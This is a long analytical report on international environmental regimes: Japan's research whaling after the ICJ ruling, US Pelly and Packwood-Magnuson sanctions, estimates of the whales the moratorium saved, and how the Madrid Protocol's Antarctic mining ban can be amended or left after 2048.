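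Abraham's point about the burden of proof is the hardest to answer, since courts do not usually presume that a government is acting in bad faith. But only Japan knew why it had chosen 850, so it was fair to ask it to explain the number. If the judges had required conclusive proof of bad faith, almost any government with a plausible research plan would have won, and in practice governments would still have decided for themselves whether their whaling qualified for the exemption.

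### Japan's new program

Japan said it would comply with the ruling, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). It killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It also cut its North Pacific catch from 224 whales in 2013 to 153 in 2016, but the catch had risen to 306 by 2018.

The other members of the whaling commission tried to use the ruling to tighten control. In September 2014 they passed a resolution asking governments to issue no new permits until the Scientific Committee had reviewed the plans and the commission itself had made recommendations. The commission met only every two years, so Japan would have had to wait until 2016. But the resolution was not binding, and Japan sent its fleet out in December 2015, even though a panel of experts convened by the committee had concluded early that year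 that Japan's proposal for NEWREP-A had not shown a need to kill whales. In 2016 the members set up a working group to examine permits more closely, but it too could only give advice.

Japan also made another lawsuit harder in October 2015 by telling the United Nations that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the living resources of the sea.

NEWREP-A did address some of the court's criticisms. It was limited to 12 years, left out fin whales and humpbacks, and planned to kill 333 minkes a year, 61 percent fewer than JARPA II had planned. Its whalers also caught about as many whales as planned, an average of 334 a season. But JARPA II had fallen so far short of its target that it averaged only 199 whales a season in its last four seasons. The ruling therefore reduced the number of whales Japan said it needed, but probably not the number it killed in a typical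 season, unless its fleet would otherwise have returned to its larger earlier catches.

Antarctic whaling ended after the 2018/19 season, when Japan left the commission. Weak demand may have made this easier. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2014) reported Greenpeace's claim that Japan's whale meat market was collapsing and that the Antarctic hunt had long been unprofitable. But Greenpeace campaigns against whaling, and losses alone would not necessarily have ended the hunt, because the institute that ran it received government subsidies.

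### Does it matter who decides?

The convention's other exemption, for indigenous hunts, requires a vote. The Scientific Committee advises on how many whales hunters can take without harming a stock, and a hunt is lawful only if the members then write a limit into the Schedule by a three-quarters majority. A research hunt needed no vote, so its opponents had to find another way to stop it.

Catches under the two exemptions diverged. Indigenous hunters killed 357 whales in 1986 and 365 in 2022, and never many more than 400 in the years between. Japan's research catch rose from 273 whales in 1987/88 to 1,243 in 2005, when the country ran programs in both oceans. This fits the idea that who decides how to use an exemption matters more than whether a treaty has one.

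But the two kinds of hunt differ in other ways. Subsistence hunters supply their own communities, whose needs change slowly, while Japan had a national market and a large fleet. Subsistence hunters have also killed about 12,600 whales under their exemption since 1986, around two-thirds as many as whalers killed for research. And outside control has failed at least once. In 2012 the members rejected the limits Denmark had proposed for Greenland, but Greenland's hunters still killed 198 whales the next year.

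Self-judgment does not always lead to abuse. Every member of the commission had the same right to issue research permits, but since the ban only Japan, Iceland, Norway and South Korea have used it to kill whales. The last three killed far fewer than Japan, and each stopped using it. A self-judged exemption seems dangerous mainly when a member badly wants to continue the banned activity and can pay for it.

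Even in Japan's case, a treaty without the exemption might not have saved more whales. Japan's fleet killed 1,941 minkes in its last Antarctic season under the country's objection to the ban, about seven times as many as in its first research season there. If Article VIII had not let Japan keep its fleet at sea, Japan might have kept its objection despite American pressure, or left the convention thirty years earlier than it did.

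## What pressure outside the treaty limited whaling, and what did the ban save?

The International Whaling Commission cannot punish a member that exceeds a catch limit. The strongest pressure on whaling countries came from the United States, which threatened to stop buying their fish or to keep their fishing boats out of American waters. In the 1980s these threats led Japan to give up its objection to the ban. A few years later the United States had no foreign fishing rights left to take away, and it has never banned a country's imports over whaling. Since then, weak demand for whale meat has probably limited hunting more than American pressure has. The ban very likely saved many whales, mostly minkes, but the number depends on how fast the market would have shrunk without it.

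### Two American laws

Congress passed the Pelly Amendment in 1971 because Denmark, Germany and Norway had exempted themselves from a ban on catching Atlantic salmon on the high seas by objecting to it, and Danish boats in particular kept fishing. The amendment tells the Secretary of Commerce to "certify" to the president any country whose fishing or whaling "diminish[es] the effectiveness" of an international conservation program. The president may then ban imports of that country's fish products, or do nothing. Because a hunt can weaken a program without breaking its rules, a country that has lawfully objected to a catch limit can still face sanctions.

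By 1978 the government had certified five countries under the law over whaling. It certified Japan and the Soviet Union for their minke catches in the 1973/74 season, but President Ford declined to ban imports, partly because of progress at the whaling commission's June 1974 meeting, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The other three, Chile, Peru and South Korea, took steps to join the commission after learning of the possible sanctions, writes Hawes (1994) in *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) that presidents had won promises of compliance each time without imposing sanctions.

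Congress still wanted a threat that presidents could not waive. In 1979 it passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, which put at risk the fish allocations that the government gave foreign fleets within 200 miles of the American coast. If the Secretary certified a country for undermining the whaling convention, the government had to cut that country's allocation by at least half. If the country had not satisfied the Secretary within a year, it lost the suspended share for good and could get no new allocation while the certification lasted.

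### How Japan gave up its objection

Japan had objected both to the 1982 ban and to an earlier zero limit on sperm whales in part of the North Pacific, but certification would have cut its fishing fleet's American allocation by at least half. In a deal with the United States on November 13, 1984, Japan promised to end commercial whaling by April 1, 1988, and to withdraw both objections. In return, the Secretary of Commerce promised not to certify Japan if it kept to agreed limits until then. The sperm whale limits were 400 in each of the 1984 and 1985 coastal seasons and 200 in each of the next two.

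Wildlife groups had sued a few days earlier to force the Secretary to certify Japan. They argued that any catch above the commission's limits undermined the convention, and two lower courts agreed. After the first ruling, Japan said it would withdraw its objection to the ban only if the American government got the decision reversed. The American government lost its appeal, but Japan announced the withdrawal anyway. According to *U.S. Sanctions Against Japan for Whaling* (2001), Japan reserved "the right to withdraw the withdrawal", depending on the Supreme Court's decision.

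In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. Congress had made the penalty automatic once the Secretary certified that a country had diminished the convention's effectiveness, but had never defined what that meant. The majority therefore left that judgment to the Secretary, who could reasonably decide that a firm promise to stop in 1988 would protect whales better than a penalty Japan might defy. Justice Marshall, writing for the dissenters, pointed out that until 1978 the Secretary had certified every country that exceeded the whaling quotas, and he accused the executive branch of disobeying the law.

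The dissenters had a point, because a penalty that an official can avoid by not certifying anyone is hardly automatic. But the ruling preserved the deal. If the government had lost, it would have had to punish Japan for whaling it had agreed to tolerate, and Japan had kept the option of restoring its objection.

Norway had no fishing allocation in American waters, so the United States could threaten it only with an optional import ban. Norway paused its commercial hunt but kept its objection. The Soviet Union did have an allocation, and Hawes credits penalties under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment with helping to end Soviet whaling in the mid-1980s. The two countries with fishing rights to lose gave up more than Norway did, though three countries are too few to prove much.

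This advantage did not last. Foreign allocations shrank as American boats took over the fishing in the 200-mile zone. In February 1988 the Secretary certified Japan over its new research hunt in the Antarctic, and in April President Reagan imposed the fishing penalty but no import ban. By then Japan's allocation was zero. Sumi (1989) calls the sanctions "purely symbolic" in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*, a critique of American policy by a Japanese law professor. Japan had given up its objection partly to protect fishing rights that it lost within about three years.

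### Why did later threats achieve less?

The United States certified Norway, Japan and Iceland ten times between 1986 and 2014:

| Country | Years certified | Import ban | Loss of fishing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1986, 1990, 1992, 1993 | None | None; it had no allocation |
| Japan | 1988, 1995, 2000 | None | In 1988 and 2000, when it had no allocation to lose |
| Iceland | 2004, 2011, 2014 | None | None |

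The most serious test came in 1993, when Norway resumed commercial whaling. Clinton (1993) told Congress that this was "serious enough to justify sanctions" and ordered a list of Norwegian seafood imports that could be banned. But he delayed any ban until diplomatic efforts were exhausted. According to Hawes, White House officials said that one consideration was Norway's recent help in brokering the agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A ban might also have been illegal, because the Pelly Amendment allowed only import bans that were consistent with world trade rules. In 1991 a trade panel had found against an American embargo on Mexican tuna that was meant to protect dolphins.

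Companies put some pressure on Norway too. Several large German firms stopped buying many Norwegian goods, and Burger King canceled a large contract for frozen fish. Norwegian whalers still nearly filled their commercial quota of 160 minkes that year. The European Commission warned that continued whaling could hurt Norway's bid to join the European Community, but the threat no longer mattered after Norwegians voted against joining in 1994.

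The United States treated Japan with a similar mix of warnings and restraint. In September 2000, after Japan added two species to its North Pacific research hunt, President Clinton again denied it fishing rights in American waters and asked officials to consider trade measures (White House's *President Clinton Directs U.S. Actions in Response to Japanese Whaling* (2000)). In December he decided against an import ban for the time being. Clinton noted in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Japanese Whaling Practices* (2000) that this was Japan's third certification for research whaling.

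It is easy to give the threat of sanctions too much credit, as Iceland's case shows. After certifying the country in 2011, the United States applied diplomatic pressure but no sanctions. Iceland caught no fin whales the following season (Alexander, *The International Whaling Convention (IWC) and Legal Issues Related to Aboriginal Rights*, 2013). But the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2014) attributes the two-year break in that hunt to a slump in the Japanese market after the 2011 earthquake. Iceland's whalers resumed the hunt in 2013 and killed 134 fin whales. When the United States certified Iceland again in 2014, this time over its whale exports, Iceland's government said the decision had no legal or scientific basis. President Obama again chose diplomacy (Nature World News, *Obama issues memo on Icelandic whaling*, 2014).

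According to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, the United States did carry out its threat of an import ban in a case unrelated to whaling, when it used the Pelly Amendment against Taiwan in 1994 over illegal trade in rhino and tiger parts. Congress had widened the law in 1992 to let presidents ban imports of any product, not just fish and wildlife. But a threat that presidents repeat over whaling for decades without carrying it out is unlikely to remain effective, and US relations with Norway, Japan and Iceland always involved more than whales.

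### A small market for whale meat

Since 1986 the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has barred commercial trade in nearly all large whales. Like the whaling convention, it lets members opt out. A member can lodge a reservation when it joins or when the members add a species to the banned list, and it then counts as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan, Norway and Iceland have reservations for fin and minke whales, so they can trade those whales with one another but not with the many countries that accept the ban.

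This makes exporters depend heavily on Japanese buyers. Iceland's only fin whaling company, Hvalur, sells mainly to Japan and has often left its ships in port. It caught no fin whales from 2019 through 2021. In June 2023 Iceland's government suspended the hunt until the end of August because of concerns about how whales died. Hvalur did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, and in 2025 it blamed falling prices in Japan.

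But Hvalur's ships sailed again in June 2026 amid protests (South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026)). They caught 93 fin whales in a 94-day season, even though bad weather kept them in harbor for about 25 days, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). The government plans a bill to ban commercial whaling permanently, but parliament had not passed it as of September, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026). Prices and Icelandic politics changed over these years, while the international rules stayed the same.

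People in Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and only a few thousand by the 2010s. That drop overstates the fall in demand, because catch limits also cut the supply. Norway's unused quotas are better evidence of weak demand.

Subsidies, by contrast, help keep whaling going. Japan's government has budgeted about five billion yen a year for whaling since it returned to commercial hunting in 2019. Norway's government argued in 1993 that whaling income hardly mattered to the national economy but was very important to some coastal families. A government that values whaling for such reasons may support it at a loss, so a weak market does not guarantee that hunting will end.

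### How many whales did the ban save?

Whalers killed 14,810 whales in 1980 and 666 in 1988, a fall of 96 percent, according to whaling commission figures that Hawes cites. Hawes attributes the longer decline largely to American efforts. Catches fell every year between 1980 and 1988, including the years before the ban took effect. In the early 1960s, whalers had killed more than 60,000 whales a year, so most of the decline came before governments voted for the ban.

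Whalers had already depleted many of the species they wanted, and the commission had closed one hunt after another. Blue and humpback whales had been fully protected since 1966, and rules dating from 1975 closed depleted stocks to commercial whalers. Sumi points out that even before the 1982 vote, factory fleets could no longer hunt blue, fin, right, humpback or gray whales, and that minkes were the only commercial target left in the Antarctic. At the 1980 meeting, Canada's delegate argued that this system already provided "selective moratoria" where the science called for them.

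The ban's direct effect was therefore mostly on minke hunting, along with smaller hunts for species such as sperm whales. The total number of whales saved is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated. Before the ban took hold, the Soviet and Japanese hunts in the Antarctic and Norway's hunt together killed about 6,970 minkes a year. At that rate, they would have killed about 258,000 from the 1985/86 season through 2022. All commercial and research whaling actually killed 48,849 whales over those 37 years, so by this estimate the ban and the pressure behind it saved about 209,000.

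But if demand had collapsed and those hunts had shrunk steadily to nothing over 20 years, they would have killed about 70,000 whales, and the ban would have saved only about 21,000. Neither estimate of the whales saved is a forecast, and both leave out smaller hunts that might have continued. The tenfold gap between them comes entirely from the assumption about how long whaling would have stayed profitable, or how long governments would have subsidized it.

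Catch figures cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of American pressure. Japan might have kept its objection and gone on whaling commercially if the United States had not threatened its fishing fleet. But without the ban, the United States could have enforced only the older quotas, which still allowed thousands of minkes a year. The ban and American pressure were probably both necessary for the sudden drop in Japan's Antarctic catch after 1987.

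The recovery of whale populations is even weaker evidence of the ban's effect. California gray whales quadrupled between 1946 and the early 1990s, when American officials took them off the endangered list, but their protection began long before 1982. In 1976 experts estimated the world's bowhead whale population at about 2,000, and in 1988 the commission estimated 7,500 in the seas around Alaska alone. A population would have to grow by more than 11 percent a year to increase that much, which is implausible for an animal that usually has one calf every three or four years. Much of the apparent increase must come from better counting. Right whales still numbered fewer than 5,000 worldwide in 1990, after decades without legal commercial hunting.

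The minkes that the ban did spare were already numerous. In 1992 the commission's scientists estimated about 87,000 in the northeastern Atlantic, with a 95 percent confidence range of 61,000 to 117,000. The ban may have helped rarer whales indirectly. Whalers had falsified their catch reports under the old quotas, and those who stopped hunting could no longer pass off protected whales as legal catch. Nobody can say how many whales this saved, because whalers would have hidden the catches that the ban prevented.

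## How did a plan to regulate Antarctic mining turn into a ban that is hard to lift?

In 1988 the countries that jointly run Antarctica finished a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict rules. Australia and France refused to join it, and it could not take effect without them. By October 1991 the same countries had agreed to ban mining instead. The United States insisted on a way to leave the ban, and got one that no country can use before 2053. The ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048.

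### The bargain of 1959

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claim parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some claims overlap, and other countries recognize none of them, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). The United States and Russia have made no claim but say they have a basis for one.

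The signatories could not settle these disputes, so they froze them. Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) lets a state join without giving up its own claim or accepting anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim, and nothing a state does in Antarctica counts for or against an old one. Scientists can work under this arrangement without much trouble, but mining companies would find it harder because they need to know who can license them and tax their profits.

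The twelve signatories have permanent voting rights. A country that joins later can vote only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. New measures take effect once all the voting states (the Consultative Parties) entitled to attend the meeting have approved them, so each has a veto. They may inspect one another anywhere in Antarctica at any time, including from the air, and every country must announce its expeditions in advance.

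### A convention that would have allowed mining

The treaty's negotiators left minerals out in 1959 because they thought it was too early to deal with them. The subject came back in 1970, when prospecting companies asked about searching the seas around Antarctica. The governments consulted scientists, who judged the risks of mining to be great, but not great enough to rule it out from the start. Later in the decade the Consultative Parties urged everyone to refrain from mineral exploration and mining "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime", according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a note in a US State Department handbook.

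This was already a kind of moratorium, but like Iceland's later promise on whaling, it was voluntary and depended on the progress of talks. That condition gave governments a reason to keep negotiating. They also faced competition from the United Nations, which was taking a growing interest in the continent. From 1991, any Consultative Party could also call a conference to review the 1959 treaty. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 study for the US Congress, doubted that this date mattered as much as some suggested, but noted that having a minerals agreement by then would look good.

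After six years of talks, 20 Consultative Parties and 13 other members of the treaty adopted a minerals convention in Wellington, New Zealand, on June 2, 1988 (Yoshida, in *The Adoption of the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource*). The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) divided mining into stages and made the early ones much easier than the later ones:

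- **Prospecting** covered surveys, samples and drilling to a depth of 25 meters. It needed no permission, only nine months' notice.
- **Exploration** covered deeper drilling to find out whether a deposit was worth mining. It could begin only after a commission had opened the area, and a single formal objection from a member of the commission would keep the area closed. A committee of about ten states then had to approve a plan for the work.
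- **Development** meant mining itself and needed a further permit from the same committee.

Negotiators designed the committees around the frozen territorial claims. Each committee would normally have had four states with claims and six without, and would always have included the United States, the Soviet Union and any state that claimed the area. Approving a plan would have required two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the states with claims and a majority of those without. No mining activity could have gone ahead until it was judged to pose no significant harm to air, water or climate, and until somebody was judged able to respond to an accident. Companies would have been liable for environmental damage even if they were not at fault, and none could have applied to explore until governments agreed on separate liability rules.

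Supporters of the convention could argue that it protected Antarctica well, because it would have replaced voluntary restraint with binding law and let any commission member keep an area closed for as long as it objected. But a member could drop its objection at any time, and once an area was open, no single state could stop a mine there. The convention also rested on the assumption that mining could be compatible with protecting the environment, which more and more people doubted.

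### How two governments stopped it

On May 22, 1989, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that the country would not sign the convention and would seek a ban on mining instead. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the two leaders said that mining was incompatible with protecting a fragile region that was also important for monitoring global changes. They had public support. The Cousteau Society and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of environmental groups, had gathered 1.5 million signatures against mining in less than a year, according to ASOC's *World Park Antarctica*.

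Two refusals were enough to block the convention because of its conditions for taking effect. Sixteen Consultative Parties had to ratify it, including every state needed to set up its committees for all parts of Antarctica. Each committee had to include the states that claimed its area, so each of the seven claimants had a veto. The law article *Death of a Treaty* concludes that French and Australian opposition stopped the plans for ratification. Nineteen states signed the convention, but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

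The refusal shocked the other members, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016). At the members' meeting in Paris in October 1989, Australia and France proposed turning Antarctica into a wilderness park. Britain and the United States would not discuss it and wanted to talk about putting the convention into practice. Neither side gave way, but both knew that walking out could destroy the treaty system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Britain Rebuff Bid to Reserve Antarctica for Wildlife*. They agreed to meet twice in Chile the next year, once on protecting the environment and once on liability for mining accidents.

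Australia and France could block the convention by themselves but could not impose a ban, which also needed everyone's consent. The deadlock left only the voluntary restraint of the 1970s, which was meant to last while talks on mining rules made progress. Governments that wanted mining rules and those that wanted a ban both had reason to dislike that outcome. This may help explain why they finished the Madrid Protocol less than a year after formal talks began in November 1990. The legal scholar S. K. N. Blay called it ironic that a mining ban originated in a convention that permitted mining.

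### What the United States asked for

By the end of April 1991, delegates in Madrid had a draft ban and hoped to adopt it on June 23, the 30th anniversary of the Antarctic Treaty's entry into force. The chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said it would last at least 50 years but was "not a permanent ban", because future generations could change it (The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*).

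In June the United States decided that the ban would be too hard to change. It forced the others to postpone the signing, though all 25 were ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told parliament that the parties had failed to agree on the review article, and that the Americans wanted more time to consider how governments could amend the ban (Hansard, 1991). *U.S. targets last wilderness*, an article in the Australian activist newspaper Green Left, reported that the United States had proposed letting any country leave on two years' notice. Green Left was hostile to the American position, but the report is plausible because the 1988 convention also allowed this.

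The other governments offered a compromise that let countries leave on two years' notice, but only after a review conference had agreed to change the ban and the change had failed to take effect. President George H.W. Bush accepted on July 3, saying the new text protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991)). The parties adopted the protocol that October, and all the Consultative Parties signed it within a year.

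Like the right to object in the whaling convention, this exit brought in a powerful government that might otherwise have refused. But Norway could use its objection to the whaling ban from the first day, while countries must wait more than half a century before they can use the Antarctic exit.

### What the protocol requires

Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* bans mining in a single sentence with no end date. Article 25 sets the rules for changing the ban.

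The Consultative Parties can amend the protocol at any time if all of them agree, and the amendment takes effect when all of them have ratified it. Until January 14, 2048, this is the only way to lift the ban.

From January 14, 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force, any Consultative Party can request a review conference, which must then meet "as soon as practicable". If no party requests one, no conference is held. Adopting an amendment there takes a majority of the parties to the protocol, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. At least 20 of those 26 must therefore vote in favor, and any seven can block the change. The seven countries with territorial claims were all among the 26, so they could block it by themselves.

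The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991. Those 26 made up 90 percent of the 29 Consultative Parties in 2016, so their ratification alone would currently meet the three-quarters requirement. Further ratifications would be needed only if the number of parties rose to 35.

The list of 26 states was fixed in 1991. A country that wanted to mine Antarctica could recruit new parties to the protocol to help build the simple majority, as critics accused Japan of doing in the whaling commission, but it could not add them to the list. Persuading opponents to stay away would not help either, because an amendment needs the support of three-quarters of all 26 states, not just of those that vote.

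The ban continues unless binding rules on Antarctic mining are in force, including an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The rules must also protect the interests of countries on all sides of the dispute over territorial claims. Any proposal to change Article 7 at a review conference has to include such rules. Before lifting the ban, governments would therefore have to write something much like the 1988 convention, which took six years to negotiate and never came into force. The Consultative Parties could remove this condition too, but only if they all agreed.

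Under the protocol's walk-out clause, if a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change is not in force three years later, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, even if it voted against the change. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after it gives notice.

The walk-out clause matters because a change to the mining ban could easily miss the three-year deadline through ordinary delay, even if no government opposed it. The protocol needed ratification by the same 26 states, and that took more than six years. After the deadline, any country could leave without the others' consent. The vote at the conference is therefore the last point at which opponents of mining could be sure of keeping every country in.

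### Is a majority enough after 2048?

Secondary sources disagree about the threshold for adopting a change. The Australian Antarctic Program says a conference could adopt one by a majority of all Consultative Parties, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024) gives the threshold as three-quarters of the Consultative Parties and adds that a mining regime would require consensus.

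Neither account is quite right about adoption. Article 25 requires "a majority of the Parties", and the protocol's opening lines define the Parties as the states that have joined it, whether or not they can vote at the annual meetings. The three-quarters threshold applies only to the states on the 1991 list. Antarctic governments usually decide by consensus, which may be why people assume it applies here too.

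After 2048, a majority that includes 20 of the original 26 can adopt a change, but the change cannot take effect until all 26 have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore prevent a legal mining regime from replacing the ban, though the others would still be free to leave.

### Why people think the ban expires in 2048

The mistake of thinking the ban lasts only 50 years is older than the protocol. On May 1, 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Exploitation of Antarctica Banned* (1991) reported a tentative agreement to ban mining "for at least 50 years". That fairly described how long the ban would be almost impossible to change, but it is easy to read as the length of the ban. The American government had pressed hardest for a way out of the ban, but Bush (1992), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Antarctic Treaty Protocol on Environmental Protection*, called it "an indefinite ban" that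 only unanimous agreement could change for at least 50 years.

Later writers have often treated 2048 as a deadline. Diálogo Américas' *The Future of the Coldest, Windiest, Driest, Highest Place on Earth* quotes the review clause correctly but then says that in 2048 the parties could reject the ban and start stripping the continent of its minerals. That omits the conference vote, the ratifications and the mining regime that lifting the ban would require.

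In 2016 all 29 Consultative Parties passed a resolution, proposed by the United States, that declared their "firm commitment" to keeping the ban. The resolution was partly a response to inaccurate reports that the protocol would expire, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). In the French legal study *Interdiction de l'exploitation minière en Antarctique, une réalité menacée ?* (2018), Choquet argues that the conditions for lifting the ban are far stricter than they appear.

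Even with these corrections, 2048 still poses a risk to the ban. Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's mining ban may face meltdown, but let's pretend everything's chill* (2023) warns that a review conference could end in a mining deal or a walkout, and the protocol allows both. Before 2048, one government can protect the ban against all the others, but after that it takes seven governments from the 1991 list to ensure that no country can leave.

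### A country that wants to mine in 2050

Suppose that in January 2050 a Consultative Party decides to mine in Antarctica and wants to do so legally. It has these options:

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Shortest time under the protocol | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous amendment | All Consultative Parties, which must also ratify | No minimum | 2050 |
| Amendment at a review conference | A majority of parties, including 20 of the 26, to adopt; all 26 and three-quarters of current Consultative Parties to ratify | No minimum | 2050 |
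| Leaving after an amendment stalls | A majority of parties, including 20 of the 26, to adopt | Three years' wait and two years' notice | 2055 |

The dates for the two amendments are based on the assumption that governments could negotiate and ratify a mining regime within months, which is unrealistic. If the negotiations took six years, as they did for the 1988 convention, and ratification took as long as it did for the Madrid Protocol, mining could not begin until about 2062.

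Leaving would be only slightly faster. If the country asked for a conference in January 2050, and the conference somehow met and adopted an amendment that same month, the country could give notice of withdrawal in January 2053 and be out in January 2055. With six years of negotiations first, it would be out in 2061. Even a government that asked on the first possible day, in January 2048, could not get out before January 2053, so nobody can legally mine in 2050 by this route.

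If the amendment got only 19 votes from the list of 26, the country would have no right to leave. It could request another conference, since the protocol doesn't limit requests, but it would face the same vote again.

Countries may also be able to escape the ban through the Antarctic Treaty itself. Since 1991, any Consultative Party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, where an amendment needs only a majority of the members present, including a majority of the Consultative Parties. If the amendment is not in force two years after members receive the text, any member can leave the treaty on two years' notice. It is unclear whether leaving the treaty would also release a country from the mining ban. Under the 1988 convention, a country that left the treaty would also have left the convention, but the protocol has no such rule. No government has ever called a review conference.

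The country could also ignore the ban and start mining. Other parties could then take the country to binding arbitration, although the arbitrators could not rule on who owns the land.

Even a country that left the protocol legally would remain a member of the Antarctic Treaty. Other governments could inspect its mine at any time, and under Article IV the mine would give the country no right to the territory. If the mine were in an area that Australia or Chile claims, that government could still say the minerals belonged to it.

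## Would the Antarctic ban hold if mining became profitable?

No state has mined in Antarctica, but cost alone could explain that, so the ban may never have stopped anyone. Russia has come closest to testing it, by surveying the surrounding seabed for oil and gas and calling the work scientific research. Other governments have done little in response. If mining became profitable, the ban would probably still keep private companies out, at least until 2048. A state-owned company would be harder to stop if its government wanted the oil badly enough.

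### Why has nobody mined there?

*The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, a 2026 analysis by the former American diplomat William Muntean for CSIS, a Washington think tank, ranks legal and political obstacles well below natural ones. Ice up to three miles thick covers most of the land. At sea, winds can exceed 100 miles an hour, and a new storm arrives almost every week. For much of the year the sea ice stops even heavy icebreakers, and icebergs endanger anything in the water. A company would have to build its own port, airport and hospital, in a region where only about 1,500 people spend the winter.

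Muntean cites a geologist who estimated in 2018 that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel before anyone could extract it in Antarctica at a profit. The highest price ever was about $150, in 2008. But Muntean doesn't name the geologist or give the calculation, so the $200 estimate is hard to check.

It is at least plausible that drilling for oil in Antarctica would have been unprofitable at 2019 prices. That year, the head of Russia's subsoil agency said that an offshore Arctic field would be profitable only at $130 to $140 a barrel, more than twice the current price, according to AOG Digital's *Russia* (2019). An Antarctic field would be farther from ports and customers.

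An older estimate suggests the threshold could be lower. *Potential Mineral Resources in Antarctica*, a chapter of the 1989 study for the US Congress, concluded that a field would need at least several billion barrels of recoverable oil, and prices would have to at least double, before drilling could be profitable. Oil then cost a little under $20 a barrel, so double that would be roughly $100 in today's money. The price has risen above that level several times since.

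Nobody has found such a field. According to the 1989 study, there were no known mineral deposits of commercial interest. *Assessment of Undiscovered Conventional Oil and Gas Resources of the Larsen Basin* (Schenk, Mercier and colleagues, 2025), a US Geological Survey report, estimates that one Antarctic basin holds 269 million barrels of recoverable oil, enough to supply the world for about three days. The basin may also hold 14.3 trillion cubic feet of gas, but gas is harder to ship. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has ever drilled an oil exploration well in Antarctica, the only continent without one, according to *Antarctica*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer.

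The legal obstacles go beyond the ban. Because territorial claims are frozen, no government can grant a company exclusive rights that every other country would respect, so a rival could drill into the same deposit. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, so the company could not count on keeping its finds secret. A 1990 American law makes it illegal to mine in Antarctica, finance mining there or knowingly assist it. That law would still bind American companies if the United States left the protocol, unless Congress repealed it. Muntean also expects environmental groups to campaign against any product made with Antarctic minerals.

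Cost is the simplest explanation for why nobody has mined in Antarctica, since nobody mined there before the ban either. But the ban may help to keep mining unprofitable. A company can't learn whether a field would be profitable without drilling exploration wells, which the ban forbids, and it has little reason to develop equipment for a place where it isn't allowed to mine.

Most of the other obstacles matter less to a foreign state-owned company. It can ignore American law, does not need private lenders and may not care about its reputation. Muntean accepts that such a company might try to mine.

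### What did Russia do?

Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned geological company, has sent the survey ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* to Antarctica in most years since the ban took effect in 1998, usually through Cape Town. The ship tows 18 airguns that fire pulses of sound into the water. The echoes show the depth and shape of rock layers below the seabed, and so where oil might have collected, but only drilling can show whether any is there. The surveys extend across about 4.5 million square kilometers, an area larger than the European Union, according to *Westminster moves to counter Russian 'mining' in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe* (2025) by Tiara Walters, a South African journalist who has investigated the ship for years.

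In February 2020 Rosgeo announced that the seas off East Antarctica could hold 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons. That is about 500 billion barrels, or 15 years of world oil consumption, according to Daily Maverick's *Putin's oil and gas man joins secretive Antarctic Treaty meeting in Milan* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica* reports that Rosgeo's ship had been working that season in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off a coast that Norway claims.

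In 2024, many news outlets wrongly reported that Russia had found 500 billion barrels of oil in the Weddell Sea, which Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim. Rosgeo has surveyed the Weddell Sea at least six times since 2011 but, as Daily Maverick pointed out, has not published any estimate of reserves there. It had not discovered 500 billion barrels anywhere else either. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, traces the number to a 2020 Rosgeo document about assessing the oil and gas prospects of the Antarctic shelf. The number is an estimate of what the rocks might contain, and nobody has drilled to find out.

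### Science or prospecting?

Rosgeo told Daily Maverick in 2021 that it was doing only legal scientific research. Pavel Lunev, who then ran the Rosgeo subsidiary responsible for the surveys, called them "no different from the work conducted by other members".

The subsidiary is franker in its own reports. In its 2017 report, it describes its work on Antarctic minerals as geopolitical and says the work guarantees Russia's "full participation in any form of possible future development". Its 2022 report cites a government decree under which the research should help forecast Antarctica's "mineral resource potential".

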